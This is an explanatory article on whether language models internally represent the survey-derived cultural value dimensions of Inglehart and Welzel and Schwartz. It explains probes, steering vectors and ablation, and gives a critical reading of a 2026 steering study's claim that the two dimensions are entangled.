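# Do language models contain the value dimensions that surveys find in people?

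## Value dimensions in surveys and directions in models

Since the early 1980s, the World Values Survey, an international opinion research programme, has asked people in many countries much the same questions, such as how important God is in their lives, whether most people can be trusted, and whether abortion is ever justifiable. In countries where most people are devout, most people are usually also proud of their nation and want children to be obedient, so a few of a country's answers are enough to guess many of the others. Two broad dimensions account for most of the differences between countries. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel plot countries on these dimensions in a chart called the cultural map.

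Large language models are programs that learn from a great deal of human writing to predict how a text continues. The question is whether the numbers a model computes as it processes a text contain something like the survey dimensions and, if so, whether it affects what the model writes next.

A language model probably holds some information about human values. Its training text includes sermons and atheist blogs, and predicting either one well takes some grasp of what devout people and atheists tend to think. But a model can have this information without sharing either group's values. It could store detailed facts about who values what, and those facts might not affect its answers when someone asks it for advice.

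It is now fairly clear that models store such facts. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how the people of 40 countries would answer the map's questions. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, but their estimates lagged several years behind and captured only part of how far each country had moved.

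A model's answers when nobody names a country can differ greatly from those it gives when told to answer as someone from a particular country. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave the survey questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, telling it only to respond as "an average human being". Its answers landed 0.20 units from Finland on the cultural map and 4.10 from Jordan. When they told it to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, so the model could approximate Jordanian opinion, though its default answers did not reflect it. The same instruction for Finland increased the distance to Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

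The model's store of facts about a country can therefore differ from its default answers, and finding one inside the model does not guarantee that we have found the other. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. When we say a model chooses option A over option B, we mean only that it gives A the higher probability.

### How the cultural map is made

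The map uses ten survey items, five for each dimension. *World Value Survey Data*, an undated help page at the University of Denver, lists each item's wording and its correlation with its dimension across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

| Dimension | Item | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life, from 1 to 10 | Very important | 0.91 |
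| | Qualities children should learn at home | Obedience and religious faith, over independence and determination | 0.88 |
| | Abortion | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
| | National pride | Strong | 0.78 |
| | Greater respect for authority in future | A good thing | 0.72 |
| Survival vs self-expression | Most important goals for the country | Order and stable prices, over free speech and more say for the people | 0.86 |
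| | Happiness | Not very happy | 0.81 |
| | Homosexuality | Never justifiable | 0.78 |
| | Signing a petition | Has not and would not | 0.77 |
| | Trust in other people | One has to be very careful | 0.56 |

Two of the ten items combine several answers into one score. For the item on children, respondents pick up to five qualities from a list. They gain a point each for choosing faith and obedience, and lose a point each for choosing independence and determination. For the item on national goals, they pick the two most important of four, and score 1 if both are "materialist" (keeping order, fighting rising prices), 3 if both are "postmaterialist" (protecting free speech, giving people more say in government) and 2 if they pick one of each.

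The correlations in the table are high partly because these ten items define the dimensions. Better evidence that the dimensions are real comes from questions that weren't used to define them. Belief in heaven correlates at 0.87 with the traditional end. The view that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.88 with the survival end, and dissatisfaction with household finances correlates with it at 0.89.

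The cultural map groups survey items differently than their meanings alone would. Abortion and homosexuality fall on different axes, though both are stock subjects of moral argument. Happiness and petition-signing have nothing obvious in common, but they fall on the same axis because countries where people are content also tend to be countries where people sign petitions. This makes the map a useful test for language models. A model that had picked up the pattern of differences between countries would put happiness next to petition-signing, while one that had only sorted ideas by topic probably would not.

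The technique that turns ten items into two dimensions is factor analysis. Take four imaginary countries and three items, already averaged over each country's respondents:

| Country | Importance of God (mean, 1 to 10) | Very proud of the nation (%) | Most people can be trusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 8 | 80 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 30 | 60 |

The items use different scales, so the analyst first standardises them by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Country A becomes (1.18, 0.78, 1), country B (0.78, 1.18, −1), country C (−0.78, −1.18, −1) and country D (−1.18, −0.78, 1). Each item now has a variance of 1, so the total variance to explain is 3.

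God and pride correlate at 0.92 across the four countries, and trust correlates with neither. The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the three items that varies most from country to country, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. The best weights are 0.71 for God, 0.71 for pride and 0 for trust. Countries A and B both score 1.39 on this sum, and C and D both score −1.39. The scores have a variance of 1.92, so the sum accounts for 1.92 of the 3 units of variance, or 64 percent. The analyst then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the first and finds trust on its own, which accounts for 1 unit, or 33 percent.

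Two numbers per country now replace three, with a loss of less than 3 percent. The lost part is the small difference between devoutness and pride, since A is slightly more devout than proud and B is the reverse. The procedure grouped God and pride because they rise and fall together, without any information that both relate to tradition. A person chose the name after looking at the result.

Strictly, this is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Tao and colleagues used it to rebuild the map. With real data, the first two axes are often hard to interpret because every item contributes something to both. A "varimax" rotation then turns both axes together until each item contributes as far as possible to only one of them. This doesn't change the countries' positions relative to each other.

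The names warrant some caution for the same reason. Inglehart and Welzel, in *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), describe the self-expression end in terms of participation, trust, tolerance and quality of life. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the same axis as a measure of how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Both descriptions interpret the same scores. Researchers who label a calculated direction inside a model "secular" or "conservative" are also making an interpretation, which could be wrong.

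Inglehart and Welzel report that the two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variance between countries on the ten real items. Countries' positions are also stable, with correlations from one survey wave to the next of 0.95 for survival versus self-expression and 0.92 for traditional versus secular-rational values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's remark that the self-expression dimension is "difficult to avoid finding" in any broad range of societies.

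Tao and colleagues found a much lower figure. They followed the World Values Survey's published instructions, analyzing individual respondents' answers and averaging by country only afterwards. Across nearly 400,000 sets of answers, two components explained 39 percent of the variation. This is consistent with the higher figure, because averaging by country first removes most of the variation among people within each country. In the four-country example, suppose that people within each country vary as much on each item as the countries do, and that within a country devoutness is unrelated to pride. The correlation between God and pride, calculated over individuals, then drops from 0.92 to 0.46, and the two dimensions capture 82 percent of the variance, down from 97.

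Daryani and colleagues skip the factor analysis and average each dimension's standardised items with equal weights, so that they can score survey respondents and models in the same way. Inglehart and Welzel maintain that the map comes out much the same however it is built. Still, "the model's position on the cultural map" can mean slightly different things in different experiments.

Every version of the map describes differences between populations. These differences are very large. The share of people for whom God is very important ranges from 98 percent in the most traditional countries to 3 percent in the most secular. Inglehart and Welzel argue from such figures that it is legitimate to study national averages, though the extent to which answers from different countries are comparable is disputed. They also say that a relationship between national averages need not hold between individuals.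 For example, even if countries with more religious people have prouder people on average, a religious woman in Stockholm may not be prouder of Sweden than her secular neighbour.

A dimension is a pattern of variation, such as the variation among countries on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. One language model is not a population, so researchers looking for the dimension inside it first have to choose what to compare in place of countries. They could use prompts that name different nations, invented speakers, or pairs of sentences that express opposite values. Each choice can produce a different dimension, none of them quite the one Inglehart and Welzel measured.

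### Schwartz's circle

Other experiments start from a theory about individuals. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten. In order around a circle they are:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
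- hedonism (pleasure for oneself)
- achievement (personal success by social standards)
- power (status, and control over people and resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms) and tradition (commitment to inherited customs), which lie especially close together
- benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which brings the circle back round to self-direction

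The order of the values is central to the theory. Neighbouring values express similar motives, so one action can serve both. For example, pursuing success tends to bring status. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who seeks novelty will find it hard to preserve old customs. Two axes summarise the order. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

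The evidence comes from individuals' own answers about what matters to them, in samples from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but according to Schwartz, the pattern of which values go together and which conflict recurs across samples. This makes the theory testable. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle, reaching their lowest point on the opposite side. Schwartz gives the example of more than 35,000 European Social Survey respondents who said how far they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was associated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with tradition and conformity.

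Schwartz's circle and the cultural map thus describe different things, even though "tradition" appears in both. The map places countries and shows which national averages move together, while the circle places values and shows which priorities are compatible for a person who has to act on them. A model could reproduce the circle without encoding anything about Jordan, or encode where Jordan falls on the map without reproducing the circle.

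Some of the experiments use a third scheme, the individualism-collectivism dimension that Geert Hofstede drew from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill* summarises it as a contrast between societies with loose ties, where everyone looks after themselves and their immediate family, and societies of tight groups that protect their members in exchange for loyalty.

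### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model used in one of the steering experiments, has 28 of them. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Each list is typically a few thousand numbers long. These lists must contain everything the model has computed about the text so far that it will need to predict what comes next. Researchers can record the lists and change them while the model is running.

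Information about a concept such as religion or trust is spread over many numbers in the list, not held in a single one. Much recent work assumes that it is spread in a simple way. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as the idea that models encode concepts and behavioural traits as approximately linear directions.

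A direction is a fixed pattern of change in the activation. If activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the first always rose by 0.6 for every 0.8 that the second rose as texts became more secular, the secular direction would be (0.6, 0.8). A text's position along this direction would be 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. A text with activation (5, 5) would therefore be at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Higher values would indicate more secular texts, and lower values more traditional ones.

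Real directions have to be discovered, and one way is to train a linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction, and training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions match known labels as closely as possible. For instance, a researcher could record activations while a model processes the names of countries and train a probe to predict each country's secular-rational score. The probe has to be tested on countries it was not trained on, because with thousands of weights and only a few dozen countries, it can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

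A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. If it succeeds, a simple sum can recover the information from the activations, but the model itself may never compute that sum. Some researchers also use "probing" to mean measuring the probabilities a model gives to answers A and B, which involves only the model's output and not its activations.

To change what a model writes, researchers use a steering vector, and the usual recipe begins with contrastive pairs: texts that are alike except that they express opposite values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, build theirs out of everyday dilemmas. A company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the employee either supports or opposes the plan. The situation stays the same and only the ending differs. With $n$ such pairs, the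 steering vector at a layer $\ell$ is the average difference in activation:

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{(\mathbf{s}_1 - \mathbf{t}_1) + (\mathbf{s}_2 - \mathbf{t}_2) + \dots + (\mathbf{s}_n - \mathbf{t}_n)}{n}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_1$ is the activation at that layer for the first situation with its secular ending, $\mathbf{t}_1$ is the activation for the same situation with its traditional ending, and so on through all $n$ pairs. In the two-number toy example, suppose the holiday dilemma gives (8, 9) with the secular ending and (1, 2) with the traditional one, a difference of (7, 7). Suppose a dilemma about prayer at school gives (6, 9) and (1, 0), a difference of (5, 9). The average difference is (6, 8), which is ten times the pattern (0.6, 0.8).

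Averaging the differences tends to cancel out the parts specific to holidays or schools, which vary from pair to pair, and keeps whatever all the pairs have in common. Ideally, that is the value. But if the secular endings also happened to be more formal, or to agree to a proposal more often, formality or agreement would remain in the average too.

While the model runs on a new text, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

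$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards tradition. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the toy activation (5, 5) becomes (6.2, 6.6), and its position along the secular direction moves from 7 to 9. The remaining layers continue the computation from the changed activation. If the model now gives a higher probability to supporting the company's holiday plan, the steering has worked.

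A probe's weights and a steering vector for the same value can point in quite different directions, so a probe that measures a value well may not be good for steering. Suppose the first number in an activation is a text's secularity plus some disturbance, such as the text's length, and the second number is the disturbance alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the disturbance and leaves the secularity, so its weights are (1, −1). A steering vector computed as the average difference between secular and traditional texts of equal length would change only the first number. Steering with the probe's weights would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with values.

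Probes and contrastive pairs both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. These are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, where the list of possible features is very long and only a few are active for any one text:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the number $f_i$ gives its strength in a given text and is usually zero, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The network is trained to rebuild the activation accurately from few features. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that individual numbers in an activation respond to several unrelated concepts, which the features are meant to separate. People can interpret many of the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For example, one might be active in passages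 about religious duty, and a researcher could increase its strength to see whether answers about national pride also change. But interpreting a feature is a judgement based on examples, and a feature that is active in passages about religious duty may not make the model favour religious duty.

Ablation is the opposite of steering: it takes a direction out. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction scaled to length one, then

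$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

removes a text's position along $\mathbf{u}$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. In the toy, (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose position along (0.6, 0.8) is zero. Every text now looks the same as far as that direction goes. The researcher then asks the model about the religious holidays again. If its answers are unchanged, it was not relying on this direction for them, or at any rate it had the information somewhere else as well. If they change, the direction mattered somehow, though knocking out part of a model can also do general damage, and someone has to check for that.

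### Four different claims

With these tools a researcher might report that a language model "has" a traditional versus secular-rational dimension. That sentence could mean any of four things:

1. The information is readable: a probe can recover a text's or a country's position from the activations.
2. Its arrangement resembles the human one: the directions for different values stand to each other as the map or the circle would predict.
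3. Adding the direction changes the model's answers.
4. The model uses the direction in its own choices, when nobody is interfering.

Readability is the easiest property to establish and the least informative. Any model that can place 40 countries on the cultural map must contain the relevant information, so finding it with a probe adds little to what the model's answers already showed. A probe could probably also find information that has nothing to do with the model's values, such as whether a country is an island.

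To resemble the structure that surveys find in people, a model needs more than a direction for each value. Its directions for tradition and conformity should point roughly the same way, and both should point away from stimulation. But people often write about tradition and conformity together, so a model trained on their writing could place the two directions close together just because it describes people well. We would therefore expect human-like geometry whether a model shared human values or had only learned to describe them.

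Steering vectors can also change the values a model expresses without having human-like geometry. Abootorabi and colleagues compared steering methods that average over contrastive pairs, as in the formula above, with methods that repeatedly adjust a vector until the model produces the desired output. The averaged vectors matched Schwartz's circle moderately well, with rank correlations of up to 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. The vectors tuned on output showed almost no match but steered about equally well.

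Successful steering shows that the direction can change the model's answers, but leaves open whether it normally does. A change to the activations that is larger than any in ordinary use can make the later layers behave in ways they otherwise never would. The steered model may also have simply started to speak as a devout person would, just as GPT-4o answered as a Jordanian when Tao and colleagues told it to.

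The claim that a model uses a direction is the most demanding, and it is the one most people have in mind when they ask what values a model has. Even without steering, some prompts leave a model's activation further towards the secular end than others. If the model causally uses the direction, those differences should affect its choices, and cancelling them should change those choices (the tests that can show this need controls of their own). A probe cannot establish this because it leaves the model's output untouched, and steering alone cannot either. A model might have a readable secular direction, arranged as Inglehart and Welzel would expect and consistently responsive to steering, and still decide the question about religious holidays on some other basis, such as which option sounds more considerate to the staff.

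## Steering models along the two axes of the cultural map

Early comparisons of language models with the World Values Survey looked only at the models' answers. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) rewrote survey questions as sentences with a missing word and recorded whether three multilingual models preferred, for example, "important" or "unimportant" in the gap. Across 13 languages, these preferences agreed only weakly with survey answers from the matching countries. Arora and colleagues left the cultural map's two axes for future work. Tao and colleagues later placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the map by their answers to its ten questions. All five were on the self-expression side, closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but they varied on the traditional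 versus secular-rational axis. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found the same lean towards self-expression in all ten models that they could place, four of them Chinese.

A model's answers can place it on the cultural map even if nothing inside the model corresponds to the map's axes. In June 2026, Dang and colleagues used steering to test whether models represent the two dimensions separately. They built one vector for survival versus self-expression and another for traditional versus secular-rational values, added them to the activations of three small models, and measured how the models' answers moved on the map. Each vector moved the models along both axes. If a model kept the dimensions separate, the self-expression vector should have changed its position on the other axis very little. Dang and colleagues call this "latent entanglement" and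 argue that it mirrors a correlation between the two dimensions in human societies.

Dang and Masud (2026) reported an earlier version of this experiment in May, in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. The two papers use the same scenario design, models and layers, so the later one reports the same experiment, not a replication of it.

### From dilemmas to coordinates

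Small models answer survey questions poorly. When Dang and colleagues asked the questions directly, Llama refused 10 percent of them, and 30 percent when the prompt described a person from a particular country in detail. Qwen answered, but 40 percent of its answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 whatever the country.

They therefore replaced the opinion questions with dilemmas that require a choice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas for each of the ten survey items in three settings (family, workplace and law), and the researchers selected 600 of them. They used half to build the steering vectors and half for testing. The dilemma about the company that might swap religious holidays for elective ones stands in for the question about the importance of God.

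The model reads a dilemma with two options, A and B, and has to name one. Before a model computes probabilities for the next token, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. Dang and colleagues take the logits of "A" and "B" and ignore all the others. If $z_+$ is the logit of the secular or self-expressive option and $z_-$ the logit of the other one, the score is

$$P = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

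Suppose A is the secular option, with a logit of 14, and B has a logit of 13. Then $P = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.73$. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 4 and 3 would give the same score. The secular option is randomly labeled A or B, so a model's general bias toward the letter A should mostly cancel out.

The next step rescales $P$ to the range of the original survey item. On the ten-point scale for the importance of God, a $P$ of 0.73 towards the secular end becomes about 3.4. Averaging over scenarios gives one number for each of the ten items. A factor analysis of the survey data then converts these ten numbers into two coordinates.

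This puts two different quantities on one scale. A national average of 3.4 reflects how important God is to many people, some devout and some not, while a model's 3.4 reflects how strongly it favours one option over another in a set of invented dilemmas. A model that assigned 99 percent probability to the secular option every time would score 1.1, outside the range of the human map, but it would not necessarily be more secular than a model that favoured the same options less strongly.

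### Do the dilemmas measure the two dimensions?

Two people and a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether each of the 300 test scenarios matched its topic, favoured neither option and was realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed, 239 of them unanimously. But the raters hardly ever agreed on which scenarios were faulty, and agreement between the two people was slightly below chance. One of them found 15 scenarios that weren't neutral, while the other found none. Chance-corrected agreement is often low when nearly everything passes, so this doesn't invalidate the check, but it makes the 296 passes weaker evidence that the scenarios are sound. The raters also didn't check whether scenarios meant for one axis involved the other, which is what matters for the entanglement result.

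The second test is more informative. Sixty-five Vietnamese respondents answered the ten survey questions and then made choices in 30 scenarios, three for each question. If a scenario measures the same thing as its survey question, people who say God is very important should, for example, tend to keep the religious holidays. The table gives the rank correlations between the respondents' survey answers and their choices.

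| Dimension | Item | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional vs secular-rational | Importance of God | 0.65 | Yes |
| | Respect for authority | 0.58 | Yes |
| | Qualities for children | 0.41 | Yes |
| | National pride | 0.12 | No |
| | Abortion | 0.07 | Only in a second test |
| Survival vs self-expression | Homosexuality | 0.57 | Yes |
| | Happiness | 0.20 | No |
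| | Signing a petition | 0.13 | No |
| | National goals | −0.11 | No |
| | Trust in other people | −0.30 | Yes, in the wrong direction |

Dang and colleagues count six of the ten items as significant under at least one of their two tests. For one of the six, trust, the correlation is negative, meaning that respondents who said most people can be trusted chose the trusting option less often. Five items therefore support the scenarios, and four of them belong to the traditional versus secular-rational axis. The fifth, homosexuality, is the only one on the survival versus self-expression axis.

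Dang and colleagues explain some of the failures. Their happiness scenarios set happiness against duty, which isn't the same as asking whether someone is happy, and their scenarios about national goals are really about personal decisions. The test was also weak, with three scenarios per item and 65 people from one country. Still, it is doubtful that the "self-expression" vector captures the dimension Inglehart and Welzel found. Its items on happiness, trust, petitions and national goals all failed the test. The only remaining item, on attitudes to homosexuality, is the one most like the moral questions on the other axis.

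### Building and tuning the vectors

The three models are Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. They have 3 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. All three are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions after learning to predict text.

The contrastive pairs used to compute each vector omit the options' letters, so a preference for "A" or "B" can't directly affect the vector.

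Dang and colleagues then tried each layer separately, adding the vector with a strength of $\alpha = 0.2$ and measuring how much $P$ changed. They kept the four layers with the largest and most consistent effects: layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma, and 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama. The search shows that answers are easiest to change in these layers, but Dang and colleagues go further and conclude that information about cultural values is concentrated there. A later layer might hold the same information but affect the answers less because fewer layers remain to act on the change.

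When the researchers combined the vector with a prompt, they tried vector strengths from 0 to 0.6 on held-out training scenarios and, for each country, picked the one that brought the model closest to that country's surveyed position. Above about 0.6, the model's position hardly moved any further and its text became less fluent.

### Prompting, steering and both together

The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A basic prompt described the model as a person living in the country. A detailed prompt gave it a name and answers to all ten survey questions. For example, Aarav from India thinks abortion is "rarely justifiable" and is very proud of his nationality.

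The basic prompt did almost nothing, with a significant improvement in only one of twelve combinations of model and country. The detailed prompt produced one in five of the twelve. Adding the vector to the detailed prompt did so in eleven of twelve, and the exception was Gemma on Denmark. This table averages the reported distances from the target over the four countries:

| Model | No intervention | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and vector |
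|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

With a prompt that spelled out the Vietnamese answers, Qwen remained 2.87 units from Vietnam on the cultural map. With the vector added, it came within 0.30 units. Llama barely moved with any of the methods tried.

The comparison slightly favors the vector, though, because Dang and colleagues set its strength for each country using the country's position on the map, and the prompt had no similar setting. The significance tests compare each method with the untouched model, so they don't show that the vector improves on the prompt. Gemma was sometimes further from the target country with the vector, at 1.63 units from Denmark and 1.67 from Vietnam, compared with 1.19 and 1.18 with the prompt alone.

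Oddly, all four detailed prompts also describe an unhappy person. Mateo from Mexico is "not at all happy" and Soren from Denmark is "not very happy", even though Denmark lies far towards the self-expression end of the map, and happiness is one of the items that define that end. A reversed answer scale would explain this. If the scale was reversed, the detailed prompts pushed models the wrong way on one of the ten items, and prompting may work better than it appears to here.

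Steering also made the models slightly worse at answering questions that were not about values. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the vector alone lowered accuracy from 58.5 to 56.1 percent for Llama, from 73.4 to 70.7 for Qwen and from 60.8 to 56.4 for Gemma. For Gemma, the detailed prompt alone lowered accuracy about as much as the vector did. The worst result was 53.0 percent, for Gemma with both the prompt and a vector built from prompted activations.

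### The entanglement ratio

To measure how far a vector for one axis also moves a model along the other, Dang and colleagues divide the unintended movement by the intended one:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

Say a model starts at 1.0 on the self-expression axis and 0.5 on the secular-rational axis, and steering towards self-expression moves it to 2.0 and 1.25. It has moved 1.0 unit on the intended axis and 0.75 units on the other, so $E = 0.75$. $E$ would be 0 if the vector moved the model only along the intended axis, and 1 if it moved the model equally along both.

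These are the average ratios for each model, first for the vector alone and then with the detailed prompt added:

| Model | Vector alone, all scenarios | Family | Law | Workplace | With detailed prompt, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

None of the vectors comes close to moving a model along only one axis. The paths of the two vectors nearly overlap when plotted on the map over a range of steering strengths.

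The ratio is unstable when the intended movement is small, because it divides by that movement. In a test with vectors built from one setting at a time, the self-expression vector moved Qwen by only 0.0013 units along its own axis overall, because movements in workplace and legal scenarios cancelled out. Any noticeable movement on the other axis would then give a ratio in the hundreds. For Gemma in legal scenarios, Dang and Masud report a shift of 1.0 on the intended axis and 2.3 on the other, a ratio of 2.3. The June paper gives an average of 0.77 for the same model and setting. The averages must therefore cover a different set of cases, but Dang and colleagues don't state which strengths or vectors went into them.

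The ratio also ignores direction. A vector that made a model more self-expressive and more secular would have the same ratio as one that made it more self-expressive and more traditional, though only the first would resemble the pattern among countries.

The direction of the shifts is puzzling throughout the experiment. By the formula, a positive $\alpha$ with the first vector should push a model towards self-expression, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ it moved Llama between 0.17 and 0.26 units towards survival in every setting. Positive strengths also brought the models closer to India and Vietnam, even though the unsteered models already leaned towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. The cause could be a flipped sign in the code. If it isn't, the vector does something other than add self-expression.

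### Does the coupling mirror human societies?

Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 between the two dimensions across countries and suggest that the entanglement in the models "mirrors a real sociological dependency". They went further in the May version, calling the two dimensions "a single, unified latent feature" that the models had learned from human data.

They don't work out what entanglement ratio a correlation of 0.474 would predict. The following calculation is not theirs. Let $r$ be the correlation across countries, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ the spread (standard deviation) of countries on the two axes. Among countries that are $\Delta x$ further along the first axis, the average difference on the second is

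$$\Delta y = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,\Delta x$$

This is the ordinary regression line. If the spreads are equal, the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$ is $r$, and the same holds when we start from the second axis. A model that followed the human pattern in this sense would have an entanglement ratio of about 0.47. The ratios for the vector alone are 0.72 to 0.81, more than 50 percent higher. A correlation of 0.77 would predict the middle of that range, but the two dimensions would then share 59 percent of their variance, compared with 22 percent at a correlation of 0.474.

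Unequal spreads could in principle close the gap. If one axis were $k$ times as spread out as the other, the two vectors would have predicted ratios of $0.474k$ and $0.474/k$, and their average would reach 0.77 when $k$ is about 2.9. But the two axes appear to have similar spreads. In Daryani and colleagues' sample, the 40 countries fall roughly within 0.70 units of the centre on each axis. They scaled their map differently from Dang and colleagues, so this supports the assumption of equal spread but doesn't prove it.

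With the detailed prompt, Llama's 0.53 is close to the prediction. But the sociological explanation gives no reason to expect the human pattern only with an added prompt, and only in the model that steering affects least. The differences between settings are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the correlation between countries is a single number, while Llama's ratio ranges from 0.52 in legal scenarios to 0.81 at work.

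The regression line may be the wrong comparison. The model might instead move along the main line of difference between countries, from poor and devout to rich and secular. If the two axes have equal spreads and any positive correlation, that line runs at 45 degrees and the predicted ratio is 1. The observed ratios fall between this prediction and the regression line's 0.47, and either could reasonably represent the human pattern. Almost any substantial entanglement would therefore have seemed to match one of them.

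The figure of 0.474 is less reliable than it looks, because the correlation between the axes depends on how the map is built. *World Value Survey Data* describes the standard indices as factor scores for each country after a varimax rotation, which yields axes with little or no correlation across the countries used. Tao and colleagues analysed individuals first and then averaged by country, which allows the axes to correlate across countries. For example, suppose that two people in country A have positions (2, 0) and (0, 2), and two people in country B have positions (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The correlation across the four people is zero, but the country averages, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are perfectly correlated. Dang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained 0.474, so the "sociological dependency" might be strong in one version of the map and absent from another.

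Even a perfect numerical match would not have completed the argument, because the human correlation measures how countries differ, while the entanglement ratio measures the effect of an intervention. Tall people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Similarly, a model could have learned that secular countries often value self-expression, and steering could still change its answers on one dimension without changing them on the other.

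The default positions of different models don't show the human pattern either. The coordinates that Nguyen and Ahmad give for ten models yield a correlation of −0.62 between the two axes, meaning that models with more self-expressive answers tended to be more traditional. Ten models are very few, and some of these are small and erratic, so the number could easily change. But it at least suggests that training on human text doesn't automatically link the two dimensions as they are linked among countries.

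### Other reasons for a diagonal path

The simplest alternative is that both vectors contain a general contrast between permissive and restrictive answers. Abortion is on one axis and homosexuality on the other, but people often write about both in terms of freedom, family and moral limits. Suppose this shared contrast moves a model 3 units on both axes, and each vector also contains something specific to its own axis that adds 1 unit there. Each vector then moves the model 4 units on the intended axis and 3 on the other. The ratio of unintended to intended movement is 0.75, which is about what Dang and colleagues found.

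The May paper's "single, unified latent feature" is a more extreme version of this idea, and the ratios are evidence against it. If both vectors moved the model by $a$ on the first axis and $b$ on the second, their ratios would be $b/a$ and $a/b$. The average of a positive number and its inverse is never less than 1. If the reported figures average over both vectors equally, values of 0.72 to 0.81 mean that each vector has some effect of its own. In June, Dang and colleagues used the more cautious phrase "coupled latent structures".

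A general contrast wouldn't necessarily be an artefact. In *Value change*, Li and Bond extracted a single dimension, which they call secularism, from the survey items behind both of Inglehart's axes. The positions of the axes are also partly a matter of convention. *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) compares several published pairs of cultural dimensions and concludes that they are rotations of each other, with no right or wrong placement. A model that moves 0.77 units up for every unit to the right looks entangled on the usual map, but if the axes are rotated by about 38 degrees, the same path runs along one of them. The ratio therefore indicates entanglement only if Inglehart and Welzel's axes are the ones a model ought to keep separate.

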